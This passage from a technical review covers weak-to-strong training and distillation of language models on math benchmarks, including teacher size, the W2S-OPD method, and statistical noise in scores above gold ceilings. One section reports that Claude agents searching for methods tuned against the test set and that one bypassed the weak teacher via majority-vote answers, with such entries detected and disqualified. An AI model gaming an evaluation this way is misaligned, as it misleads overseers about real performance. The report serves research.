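For the three largest students, nearly all the benefit of a larger teacher comes between 3 and 32 billion parameters, and the gains then level off, as Yuan and colleagues also found. The 32B student did slightly better with the 32B teacher, which was again the student itself, than with the 72B one. The comparison is loose because Li and colleagues filtered the problems separately for each pair of teachers. The problems that two 32B models both solved probably include harder ones than those that a 3B and a 72B model both solved.

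### What the filter leaves out

Keeping only the problems that both teachers solved requires known answers, so this is not plain weak fine-tuning. The filter makes the comparison clean, but it also removes wrong answers, which are the main reason a weak teacher does harm. For Llama 2 70B on GSM8K, removing them had cut Mistral's advantage over Gemma as a teacher from 32 points to 21.

The filter also limits what the large teacher can teach. A 72B model can solve many problems that a 3B model can't, and a strong student might learn most from those, but Li and colleagues dropped them all. In practice, someone with access to the larger teacher would keep them. For both reasons, the loss of 2 to 8 points on MATH probably underestimates what a large student loses with an unfiltered weak teacher.

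The filter also doesn't make the two sets of solutions equally sound, because smaller models probably reach more of their right answers through faulty reasoning. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) checked correct-answer solutions to MATH problems by hand and found faulty reasoning more often in those from Gemma 2 9B than in those from Gemma 2 27B. This difference could explain some of the large teacher's advantage in Li and colleagues' experiment.

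In the comparisons so far, each teacher writes the same number of solutions. When the teachers use the same amount of compute instead, the smaller one's solutions can be better for training. Bansal and colleagues let Gemma 2 9B write three solutions for every one from Gemma 2 27B, and the 27B model learned more from the smaller model's correct solutions than from its own. When the training data also included incorrect solutions, the larger model's solutions were slightly better for training, even with the same compute.

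### Did either teacher improve the student?

Li and colleagues don't report their students' scores before training, a serious gap because the students had already been instruction-tuned. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives a MATH score of 75.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After training, the same model scored 71.3% with the large teacher and 63.6% with the small one. Training on the long and short solutions from the two 32B teachers left it at about 68%.

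Prompts and grading differ between the two papers, so the true loss may be smaller. But if the published score is roughly comparable, neither teacher improved this student. The 72B model was the better teacher because it lowered the student's score less, while the 3B model brought its student's score most of the way down to its own. Wrong answers can't have caused the loss, since the training set had none.

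The larger students kept more of their lead over the teacher. After learning from the 3B teacher, the 32B student scored 76.8% on MATH, about 16 points more than the 3B model scored after training on its own solutions. It is unknown whether this training improved the 32B student.

### Small teachers that are not weak

More recent studies with larger students find that teacher size hardly matters. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had eleven reasoning models, from 4 to 671 billion parameters, write long solutions to the same 5,000 competition problems. They generated three sets of solutions per teacher, trained a separate copy of each student on every set, and averaged the results. The largest student, the pretrained Qwen3-14B, averaged 76.8% on four tests with the 4B teacher and 77.1% with the 671B one. Across all eleven teachers,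 size had almost no correlation with this student's score.

Although small, the 4B teacher scored 87.3% on the same tests, 10 points more than its 14B student. That student scored below all eleven of its teachers, so the experiment is ordinary teaching by a more accurate model. The teacher's accuracy was somewhat correlated with the result (rank correlation 0.49), but there were large exceptions. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, scored 88.3%, while its student scored 66.7%.

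Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, tested a larger student, the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B, on a much larger scale. Three reasoning models answered the same 1.89 million questions, about 30% of them mathematical, and only answers that passed an automatic check went into the training sets. The smallest teacher, the 32B model AM-Thinking-v1, produced the best student, which scored 84.3% on AIME 2024. The student of the 235B model Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 79.4%, and the student of the 671B model DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.9%. The same team built AM-Thinking-v1 and so had a reason to favor it, but the margins are large. AM-Thinking-v1 was also one of the best models of its time, so the result suggests that size is a poor way to judge a teacher.

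Two further studies found similar results with other students. *ScaleDiff* (2025) reports only slightly better results with Qwen3-235B-A22B as the teacher than with Qwen3-8B. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine teachers, using the same kind of filter as Li and colleagues to keep the 4,951 MATH training problems that all nine had solved. More accurate teachers did not reliably produce more accurate students, though the students in that comparison had at most 7 billion parameters.

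These results are consistent with the loss that Li and colleagues found, because their 3B teacher was much less accurate than their 72B one, while most of the small teachers in the later studies were nearly as good as the large ones, or better. The later results show that differences in how a teacher writes can outweigh moderate differences in accuracy.

### Why the better teacher might depend on the student

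Li and colleagues attribute the crossover mainly to the student's size. In their view, small models learn best from solutions that resemble their own writing and can't absorb the more elaborate reasoning of a much larger model. They point out that a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics gained more from the large teacher than a general model of the same size did. They also note that training on the large teacher's solutions mostly changed the student's use of stylistic words such as "But" and "Let".

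The first observation is evidence against size being the deciding factor, since the two 1.5B models differ in knowledge. The explanation also combines limited capacity with unfamiliar writing, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The 7B student gained more from the 72B teacher than any other student did. If familiarity alone mattered, one might expect this student to learn more from the 3B teacher, which is much closer to it in size.

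Yang, Lai and colleagues measured familiarity as the probability each student assigned to its teachers' solutions before training. Students tended to do better with solutions to which they had assigned a higher probability. The correlation was strongest for the smallest student (0.70 at 3 billion parameters) and weakest for the largest (0.24 at 14 billion). That supports Li and colleagues, although each correlation is based on only eleven teachers. Another measure, which favoured solutions whose tokens were surprising but still ranked high among the student's predictions, tracked results much more closely, with correlations of 0.82 or more for all five students. This suggests that students benefit from solutions that they could have written but that differ from what they would probably have produced.

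Research on on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher gives feedback on the tokens, offers mixed support. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites a 1.5B student that learned from a further-trained version of itself but gained little from a stronger 7B model. But *Data-Efficient Autoregressive-to-Diffusion Language Models via On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found the reverse of Li and colleagues' pattern. Its 0.6B student did better with a larger teacher than with one of its own size, while its 8B student scored 76.6% on the 500 MATH problems with an 8B teacher and 71.0% with a 32B one.

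Capacity may depend on a model's design as well as its size. In *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026), an ordinary 0.4B student stopped improving as its teachers grew from 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters. A version that carried information forward from token to token made better use of the larger teachers. A 3B model counts as a weak teacher only for students far larger than these two, and nobody has run a similar test on students that large.

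## Weaker models that score solutions instead of writing them

A student that copies a weak teacher's solutions picks up some of the teacher's mistakes and style. In two mathematics experiments from 2026, weak models score solutions instead of writing them for a student to copy. In the first, the student writes its own solutions and smaller models score every token. In the second, a small model judges whether finished solutions are correct.

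### Correcting the student token by token

Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a student to continue the teacher's text, but in a test the student has to continue its own. If it makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it is in a situation its training never covered. On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch by training the student on solutions it writes itself. At each position in a solution, the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

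The usual measure of how far apart they are is the reverse KL divergence. If $s$ is the problem and the text so far, $\pi_S$ the student's probabilities and $\pi_T$ the teacher's, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_v \pi_S(v \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_S(v \mid s)}{\pi_T(v \mid s)},$$

summed over all tokens $v$. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. As *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) explains, it gives most weight to tokens that the student favours, and penalises those that the teacher considers unlikely. A phrase that only the teacher would use hardly counts. Fine-tuning on written solutions works the other way, because the student has to make whatever the teacher wrote more probable, however unfamiliar it is.

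But the divergence reaches zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so a student with a weaker teacher is still trained to imitate it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with a 7-billion-parameter student that solved 56.7% of AIME 2024 and a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that solved 51.3%. On-policy distillation lowered the student's score to about 50%. The student can also pick up the teacher's style. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) compared responses on 101 features, such as connectives and punctuation. A student trained with on-policy distillation wrote more like its teacher than like the same student after reinforcement learning.

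### A target made from two small models

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, published in July 2026 by a group led by Fangxu Yu, keeps the reverse KL divergence but changes the target. The method, W2S-OPD, uses a pair of small models. In the main experiment one is Qwen3-4B, and the other is the same model after reinforcement learning with checked answers on hard mathematics problems. The student is Qwen3-8B. Its training repeats these steps:

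1. The student writes a solution to a problem.
2. The two small models and a frozen copy of the original student read it and give next-token probabilities at every position.
3. For each token, a program divides the trained small model's probability by the untrained one's. It multiplies the frozen student's probabilities by these ratios and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives the target.
4. Training lowers the reverse KL divergence between the student and the target.

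With $\pi_0$ for the frozen student and $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ for the small model after and before reinforcement learning, the target is

$$\pi_T(v \mid s) \propto \pi_0(v \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi^+(v \mid s)}{\pi^-(v \mid s)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the small models' influence, and the mathematics experiments use 1.

Take the problem about Bob's and John's roommates, at the point where a solution continues with either "2" (for the correct 2\*10+5) or "10" (for the mistaken 10+5). With invented probabilities, and ignoring all other tokens, the calculation could look like this:

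| | "2" | "10" |
|---|---|---|
| Original student | 30% | 70% |
| Small model before reinforcement learning | 20% | 80% |
| Small model after reinforcement learning | 40% | 60% |
| Target | 53% | 47% |

After its training, the small model still gives the wrong token, "10", a higher probability than the correct one, "2", and a student that matched it would too. But reinforcement learning doubled the small model's probability of writing "2", and applying the same change to the student's own 30% makes "2" the likelier token. The target is computed without checking which token is right, so if training had pushed the small model towards "10", the target would have shifted towards "10" as well.

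This construction keeps the student close to its own way of writing. Where the two small models assign the same probabilities, the ratios are 1 and the target is what the student would have written. Weaknesses that the small models share also cancel out in the ratios.

The method requires both small models to supply token probabilities over the student's vocabulary, whereas a student can copy text from any source. A human supervisor could write a solution but couldn't provide these probabilities.

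### Scores on four competitions

The tests were AIME 2024 and 2025 and the February and November 2025 rounds of the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). Each score is an average over 32 solutions per problem.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT Feb. | HMMT Nov. | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model before reinforcement learning | 21.6% | 19.9% | 10.0% | 8.2% | 14.9% |
| 4B model after reinforcement learning | 62.0% | 57.9% | 34.8% | 40.4% | 48.8% |
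| 8B student before training | 26.1% | 21.1% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 17.0% |
| Student, supervised fine-tuning | 60.2% | 54.4% | 30.7% | 37.6% | 45.7% |
| Student, ordinary on-policy distillation | 62.1% | 54.8% | 30.6% | 38.3% | 46.5% |
| Student, W2S-OPD | 68.9% | 60.1% | 35.1% | 43.1% | 51.8% |

The paper doesn't describe its fine-tuning baseline. The table lists it under distillation from a single teacher, so the student was presumably fine-tuned on solutions written by the trained 4B model, but it is unclear whether the researchers removed wrong solutions first.

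If that reading is right, copying produced most of the improvement, raising the student's average by 28.7 points, and W2S-OPD gained 6.1 more. Ordinary on-policy distillation beat copying by less than a point, so W2S-OPD's advantage comes mainly from its target and only slightly from having the student write the solutions. W2S-OPD was the only one of the three methods that took the student past the trained 4B model.

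That model is weak only in size, since it solved almost three times as many problems as the untrained student. The student also started with a low score partly because the researchers ran Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode, which switches off the long reasoning it can otherwise do. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the smaller Qwen3-4B solved 72.5% of AIME 2024 before any further training, presumably with long reasoning on, which is more than the 8B student solved after W2S-OPD. Park and colleagues warn that training can lengthen a Qwen3 model's responses and so bring back some of this reasoning even in non-thinking mode. When they repeated ordinary on-policy distillation with the pretrained versions of the 4B and 8B models, the student's average on four mathematics tests rose only from 15.0% to 20.5%, the same score as its teacher.

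The researchers illustrate W2S-OPD's advantage with a number theory problem, which is to find the smallest prime $p$ whose square divides $n^4+1$ for some $n$, and then the smallest $m$ such that $p^2$ divides $m^4+1$. The prime is 17. Any valid $m$ leaves a remainder of 2, 8, 9 or 15 when divided by 17, and the smallest solutions for these remainders are 155, 110, 179 and 134. The solution from the student trained by ordinary on-policy distillation covered only the remainder 2 and gave 155. The W2S-OPD student's solution gave the correct answer, 110, but it covered only 8 and 9 and included the false claim that there were no other remainders. Its answer was correct only because the two missing remainders lead to larger numbers than 110.

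### When both small models are weaker than the student

A second version of W2S-OPD pairs Qwen3-4B, without the extra reinforcement learning, with Qwen3-0.6B, which averaged 1.7%. This is closer to real weak supervision because both models are less accurate than the student and no correct answers are used. The student's average still rose from 17.0% to 23.0%, although nearly half of that gain comes from the November HMMT. With a 1.7B model in place of the 0.6B one, which narrows the difference between the pair, the student's average rose only to 21.7%.

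The researchers report no fine-tuning baseline here, where it would have been most informative. This is a guess, but fine-tuning on solutions from a teacher that solves 14.9% of the problems might well have lowered the student's score, as fine-tuning on Gemma's solutions lowered Llama 2 70B's.

Feng and colleagues provide better evidence that a weaker model can help a stronger one, because their 7B student began with a respectable 56.7% on AIME 2024. They rewarded the student for tokens that reinforcement learning had made more probable in the 1.5B teacher, and its score rose to 63.1%. Ordinary on-policy distillation from the same teacher had made the student worse.

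### Copying with the wrong solutions removed

Park and colleagues compared W2S-OPD with a stronger form of copying, in which the 4B teacher wrote eight solutions each time a problem came up and the 8B student trained on one with the correct answer. Yuan and colleagues had used this method with filtered traces. On AIME 2024, the teacher solved 42.5% of the problems and the untrained student solved 25.6%. Copying raised the student's score to 45.4%, and W2S-OPD raised it to 53.0%.

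On two logic tasks, however, the copying student did better. It scored 62.5% on Knights & Knaves, a puzzle about who is lying, while the W2S-OPD student scored 59.5%. On a string-manipulation task, they scored 38.0% and 35.2%. The comparison is a little unfair to W2S-OPD, because its scores are averages over five points in training, while the copying scores appear to be final ones. Only the copying student also benefited from a check of each solution's answer. Scoring therefore isn't always better than copying, at least when someone can discard the wrong solutions.

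### The same small models, but with written solutions

In *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a weaker model to guide a stronger student, the pretrained Qwen3-4B, as it writes solutions. Their target is like that of W2S-OPD, built from a 1.7B model before and after reinforcement learning, but they apply it during writing, so the student draws each token from the adjusted probabilities. They then keep the solutions with correct answers and fine-tune the student on them in the ordinary way.

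They first had to fix a flaw in the ratios. If the small model's probability for a token rises from one in a billion to one in a million, the ratio is 1,000, and the target may promote a token that neither small model would write. Their version ignores such increases unless at least one of the small models gives the token a reasonable probability.

For comparison, they fine-tuned the same student on correct solutions by more accurate models. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, after four passes through the solutions:

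| Author of the solutions | Author's score | Correct solutions | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student with the small models' guidance | 33.0% | 2,623 | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.3% | 3,467 | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.9% | 3,136 | 30.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.3% | 2,961 | 25.9% |
| Student without guidance | 13.6% | 209 | 20.8% |

The student learned most from solutions it had written itself under guidance, even though the 14B model was more accurate and supplied more solutions. On small tests, it scored only 3 points higher than when trained on the 14B model's solutions, but 10 points higher than when trained on Gemma's. Llama 2 70B had also learned more from its own solutions than from a weaker model's. Here the other models were stronger than the student, so a lack of ability can't explain why their solutions helped it less. The experiment didn't train a student on the 1.7B model's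 own solutions, which would have directly tested how much copying a weak teacher hurts.

### A weak judge of finished solutions

In the second experiment, from Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the weak teacher, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, only labels solutions to mathematics problems as correct or incorrect. The pretrained Qwen3-4B learns to make the same judgment from these labels. The training problems come from DAPO-Math-17K, a collection of competition-style problems. One test uses other problems from that collection, and a harder one uses AIME 2024 and 2025.

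When the weaker teacher scores solutions, the student trains on two-class labels, as in Burns and colleagues' original experiments. It never sees the teacher's writing, so it can't pick up the teacher's style, but it also doesn't learn to write solutions. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is based here on accuracy at judging solutions, so it isn't comparable with PGR for students that had to solve problems.

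The researchers hand-tuned several existing methods, including training on all the teacher's labels, training only on its confident labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge. They also tried a carefully written prompt with no training. Across mathematics, code and chat, most of these baselines reached a PGR of only about 0.2.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then searched for better methods. They achieved the project's headline result, a PGR of 0.97, but for predicting chat preferences, not for mathematics. The best hand-tuned method had reached 0.23 on that task. The copies could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test.

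The researchers used mathematics to test whether the chat methods worked elsewhere. They could adjust settings such as the learning rate, but not the methods themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best chat method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the method relying heavily on the untrained student's own judgments, which were much weaker for code.

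One method found on chat data, where it reached a PGR of 0.78, combines the teacher's labels with the student's own judgments. It prompts the untrained student for a judgment on each example in several different wordings, and estimates how often the teacher errs on each kind of example. It then combines the label and the judgment by Bayes' rule, so the student's judgment decides when the teacher's label is unreliable. The student trains on the combined labels, and the procedure repeats with the improved student. The method doesn't require correct labels, but the student must already judge fairly well.

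When copies of Claude worked on the mathematics task directly, one found a way to do without the teacher. The most frequent answer to a problem was usually correct, so this copy had the student approve solutions with that answer. Shi and colleagues' filter also relies on the most frequent answer usually being correct, but it counts the weak teacher's answers. Anthropic detected and disqualified entries that bypassed the teacher. The harder AIME problems didn't expose them, because methods that exploited patterns in the data also scored well there. Wen and colleagues therefore ran their main search on chat data and kept mathematics for testing the results.

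## Is training on correct solutions an upper limit?

The gold ceiling is only one model's score after one course of training. Several students with weaker teachers have scored higher. On GSM8K and MATH, this never happened with plain weak fine-tuning alone. It took a filter, the student's own solutions or preference training as well. These are the highest scores above the ceiling:

| Student and test | Best score | Gold ceiling | Problems above ceiling | PGR | Standard error in PGR |
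|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (Mistral 7B as teacher), GSM8K | 72.18% | about 72% | 3 | about 102% | 10 points |
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 81.50% | 80.36% | 15 | 120.5% | 20 points |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 35.2% | 33.2% | 10 | 121.3% | 22 points |
| DeepSeek 67B, MATH | 22.4% | 19.6% | 14 | 134.2% | 22 points |

The DeepSeek score comes from a third round of training, in which Shi and colleagues repeated their second stage with the improved student.

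These results could be due to chance. If they are real, the gold solutions may be written in a style that suits the students poorly, or training on them may add little to what a capable model can already do.

### How much of it is chance

A score depends partly on which problems happen to be in the test. If a model solves a share $p$ of $n$ problems, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

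For Llama 3 70B on GSM8K, $p$ is about 0.8 and $n$ is 1,319, which gives a standard error of 1.1 points. The teacher was 5.56 points below the gold ceiling, so an error of 1.1 points in the student's score shifts PGR by 20 percentage points. For DeepSeek 67B on the same test, the gap was 27 points, so a similar error shifts PGR by 4 percentage points.

The standard error for these students is around 2 points on the 500 MATH problems. Gemma 2B solved eight more problems than its student, and each of those problems was worth about 3 points of PGR.

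The ceiling is also uncertain, so the difference between two scores is about 1.4 times as uncertain as either score. Allowing for this, none of the four students is more than about 1.1 standard errors above its ceiling. This calculation is slightly too cautious, because both models are tested on the same problems and tend to fail on the same ones. If one model was right and the other wrong on 100 of the 500 MATH problems, the standard error of the difference would be 10 problems, compared with about 13 for DeepSeek without this correction. Even then, a lead of 14 problems would be weak evidence that a student had passed its ceiling.

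Small competition tests are much noisier. With 40 AMC problems, one problem is worth 2.5 points and the standard error can reach 8 points. Reasoning gap recovered, Yuan and colleagues' alternative to PGR, was 150% on AMC in a case where the student scored below the ceiling and the ceiling was below the teacher's score. One more correct answer would have brought the student level with the ceiling and lowered the measure to 100%. Sampling the answers adds noise too. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 random seeds each and found that changing only the seed gave scores a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, with the largest variation on AIME and AMC.

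Variation between training runs is another source of error. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), three runs of the same method with different seeds scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on the 500 MATH problems, although sampling new answers from one trained model typically moved its score by only 0.6 points. Ordinary fine-tuning seems far steadier. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 2B five times on each of three sets of MATH solutions, and the standard deviations were between 0.5 and 0.8 points. Shi and colleagues and Yang and colleagues give only one score for each setting, so it is unknown how much their students' scores vary between runs.

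### Picking the best of twenty scores

Each score in the table is also the highest of many. For each pair of models, Shi and colleagues tried 20 to 24 combinations of thresholds in their first two stages and highlighted the highest test score.

If all 20 settings produced students exactly as good as the gold-trained model, with independent errors, the best of the 20 scores would be about 1.9 standard errors too high on average. For DeepSeek on MATH, that is 3.3 points, or 40 points of PGR, so a method that only reached the ceiling would typically appear to have a PGR of 140%. The real inflation is smaller because the students share a test and much of their training data, and some settings are clearly worse than others. But it could easily explain why these students beat their ceilings by a few problems.

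Other researchers choose among checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. *Matching Supervision to the Student's Learning Capacity* (2026) reports results from the best checkpoint for each test, and Chandra and colleagues report the highest test accuracy each model reached. Choosing the checkpoint on separate problems would avoid inflating the reported accuracy.

### The same students on 5,000 problems

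Shi and colleagues provide a direct check. They retested 13 of the DeepSeek students on the full MATH test of 5,000 problems, where the standard error is below 0.6 points:

| | 500 problems | 5,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 11.4% | 9.34% |
| Gold ceiling | 19.6% | 20.12% |
| Student, threshold of 30% | 21.2% | 19.96% |
| PGR | 119.5% | 98.5% |

This student was eight problems above the ceiling on the small test and eight below it on the large one. Of the 13 students, seven had a PGR above 100% on 500 problems, but only three of those seven stayed above 100% on 5,000. The small test gives a similar picture to the large one of which settings work well, but it isn't precise enough to establish that a student has passed its ceiling, although Shi and colleagues conclude that it is a reliable substitute.

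In the three remaining cases, the student might really be better than the gold-trained model. The best of the 13 on the 500-problem test still had a PGR of 107% on the 5,000-problem test. The larger test includes the 500 problems used to select this student, so a fairer comparison uses only the other 4,500. Subtracting the small-test results from the large-test results shows that the student solved 936 of these and the gold-trained model 908. That is a PGR of about 106%, but chance could still explain a difference of 28 problems.

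The larger test may also have favoured the gold-trained model. Shi and colleagues say its problems were not used in training, but they took their training questions from Yang and colleagues, who had moved 4,500 of the 5,000 official test problems into the two training halves. If the split was random, about 2,250 of the test problems were among the student's training questions, and the gold-trained model had seen correct solutions to them.

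### Human-written solutions may be hard to learn from

The solutions in GSM8K and MATH are correct but often terse. One MATH problem is to find the distance between the points (0, 15) and (8, 0). The human solution puts the numbers straight into the distance formula. GPT-4's solution begins with the theorem it uses, then gives each calculation its own line.

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, tested whether this matters. They fine-tuned two chat models on human solutions to 1,000 problems and, separately, on GPT-4's solutions to the same problems. The starting scores come from a prompt without examples.

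| Student and problems | Starting score | Human solutions | GPT-4's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 41.3% | 43.4% | 59.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, GSM8K | 35.0% | 36.4% | 42.8% |
| Mistral 7B, MATH algebra | 18.5% | 20.6% | 30.2% |
| Llama 2 13B, MATH algebra | 12.5% | 12.6% | 15.0% |

Training on human solutions raised none of the scores by more than about 2 points, and it could lower scores on other benchmarks. Training on human solutions to the algebra problems lowered Mistral's GSM8K score from 41.3% to 26.4%, whereas training on GPT-4's solutions to the same problems raised it to 55.3%.

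Ren and colleagues suggest that familiarity explains the result. They measure it by perplexity, or how unexpected a text is to a model. They had GPT-4 paraphrase its own solutions, then sorted the versions by their perplexity for Mistral. Mistral scored 30.3% on algebra after training on the more familiar versions and 23.1% after training on the less familiar ones. Length doesn't explain the result, although GPT-4's algebra solutions had about twice as many tokens as the human-written ones. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for still more detailed steps, Mistral's algebra score fell from 30.2% to 23.9%.

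But GPT-4 is a stronger model, so its solutions may be better. To rule that out, Ren and colleagues had Mistral rewrite the human GSM8K solutions in its own style and kept the 73.7% that still passed an automatic check. Training on these raised Mistral's score to 51.0%, compared with 43.4% for the full set of originals. On algebra, only 240 rewritten solutions passed, and the difference was small. Training on them gave a score of 19.6%, compared with 17.4% for the human solutions to the same problems. The GSM8K result is good evidence that a student model can learn more from the same mathematics in different words.

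Chandra and colleagues found a similar effect with pretrained models. Their model-written solutions came from Gemma 2 27B, also a stronger model than the students, and they separated solutions with right answers from solutions with wrong ones. These are the maximum scores:

| Student and test | Human solutions | Model's solutions, all wrong | Model's solutions, all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | 17% | 19% | 23% |
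| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 19% | 23% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 39% | 59% | 58% |

Both students did better when trained on solutions that all ended in a wrong answer than on correct human ones, so training on these human solutions is not an upper limit. On GSM8K the advantage was 11 points for one student and 20 for the other, although each training set had only 594 solutions. On MATH the advantage was smaller, but over five repeated runs Gemma still averaged 18.3% with wrong solutions and 16.2% with human ones.

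Correctness still matters. Chandra and colleagues had the 27B model write solutions full of invented formulas, and Gemma 2 2B's MATH score fell to 8% when they trained it on those alone. They also read ten of the ordinary wrong-answer solutions closely and found that six had only minor problems.

Some of the advantage may come from presentation. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B paraphrase the human MATH solutions. Training on the paraphrases raised Gemma 2 2B's maximum score from 17% to 20% and Gemma 2 9B's from 30% to 37%, but average perplexity barely changed, from 3.996 to 3.873. In the paper's example, the paraphrase adds the closing sentence that the test prompt specifies. Learning to write that sentence could raise the student's score without changing its mathematics.

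*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* traces part of the effect to individual tokens. In its experiments, too, model-written training data worked better than human-written data, improving performance on the target task with less damage to other abilities. Excluding the most unexpected tokens in the human-written data from training limited the damage about as well.

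The effect isn't universal. In Chandra and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5 1.5B solved 53% of the MATH problems before training and between 52% and 56% afterward, regardless of who wrote the training solutions. Llama 2 70B scored about 72% on GSM8K after training on gold solutions but at most 66.64% after training on its own correct ones. This comparison understates the benefit of a familiar style, because the model's own solutions covered only problems it could already solve, but the model clearly learned a lot from human-style solutions.

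Style could still help explain why most of the scores above the ceiling come from Shi and colleagues. Their teachers were chat models, while Yang and colleagues' teachers had learned from gold solutions and probably wrote in a similar style. Yang and colleagues also took almost half of the GSM8K gold set, which both groups used, from another dataset, Abel, to reach 7,000 problems in each half.

### When gold solutions add little to a good prompt

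A ceiling is also easy to pass if training on gold solutions hardly improves the student. This table compares gold-trained models with the same models before training, when their prompt contained a few worked examples:

| Student | Test | With examples, before training | After training on gold solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 56.8% | about 72% |
| Llama 2 70B | MATH | 13.5% | 17.8% |
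| Llama 3 70B | GSM8K | 83.0% | 80.36% |
| Llama 3 70B | MATH | 42.5% | 33.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | GSM8K | 25% | 29% |
| Gemma 2 2B | MATH | 17% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 39% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 19% | 19% |

The two 70B models' scores before fine-tuning come from Meta's and Alibaba's reports, which used different test set-ups from those behind the gold ceilings. With the same rough correction as before, Llama 3 70B before fine-tuning would be about 2 points below the ceiling on GSM8K and 3 points above it on MATH. The last four rows are more reliable because Chandra and colleagues measured both scores themselves.

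Llama 2 70B learned from gold solutions, especially on GSM8K, but for Llama 3 70B the gold ceiling is close to or below what the model could do with a good prompt. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' preliminary tests, in which fine-tuning Llama 3 70B had little effect or made it worse. They attribute this to unstable training, in which case better settings could raise the ceiling. The style of the solutions could also explain the poor results, and the two causes can't be separated using the published results.

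Batch size and learning rate affect the score. Chandra and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on human solutions with six combinations of the two, and its best MATH score ranged from 14% to 17%. With the 27B model's correct solutions, it ranged from 19% to 23%. Tuning these settings did not make the human solutions as useful as the model's.

Training on correct solutions is therefore not a strict upper limit. On MATH, Llama 3 70B could have a PGR of 121% and still be no better than it was before training. Gold solutions added about 15 points for Llama 2 70B on GSM8K, so reaching the ceiling there is much stronger evidence that training helped.

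### Which ceiling to use

Whether a student reaches the ceiling can depend on which ceiling is chosen. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on all of a 1.5B teacher's traces. On MATH, the student recovered 58% of the gap between the teacher's score and its own score with reinforcement learning. If the ceiling were instead the score from training on the LIMO traces, the recovered share would be 107%.

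Four comparisons are useful for different purposes:

- Training on gold solutions measures what the student loses by learning from a weak teacher instead of the dataset's authors. The drawback is that correctness and style change together.
- Training on the student's own correct solutions keeps the style familiar and shows whether the teacher's writing contributes anything that the student couldn't have supplied itself. But it requires known answers and leaves out every problem that the student can't solve.
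- Training on a stronger model's solutions shows how much a better teacher would help, as in Li and colleagues' comparison of 3B and 72B teachers. A stronger teacher may also pass on methods that the student didn't have, so the result isn't a measure of the student's existing ability.
- Reinforcement learning with checked answers shows how far the student can get from its own attempts when it knows which ones succeed. It doesn't impose anyone else's style. The result depends on how long training lasts, however, and on whether the student sometimes solves the problems to begin with.

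Researchers can report more than one comparison. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), for example, compares its method separately with training on reference solutions and with reinforcement learning on final answers.

The best upper limit for measuring the harm done by a weak teacher's mistakes would come from training the student on the teacher's own solutions with only the mistakes corrected. Ren and colleagues used a similar procedure for another purpose. They had GPT-4 correct Mistral's solutions with as few changes as possible, then trained Mistral on the results. It scored 56.2% on GSM8K and 31.4% on algebra, close to its scores after training on GPT-4's own solutions. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues trained a student on corrected teacher solutions, so we can't use their upper limits to separate the harm done by wrong steps from the effect of a different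 author.

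## Why a student can beat the teacher it copies

Plain weak fine-tuning trains a student only to reproduce its teacher's solutions, so a student that beats its teacher must have departed from those solutions in ways that improved its own. In some explanations, the student learns correct answers from a teacher that is often wrong, because the teacher's errors cancel out or because the student treats similar problems alike. Burns and colleagues suggested instead that a strong student can already do the task and that the teacher's labels only bring out this ability. Which explanation is right matters for supervising models more capable than people, because training that only brings out existing ability can't take a student beyond it.

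### Averaging out scattered errors

Suppose a teacher attempts the problem about Bob's and John's roommates many times and gets the correct answer, 25, in 40% of its attempts. Its wrong answers might be scattered, or they might all come from overlooking the word "twice":

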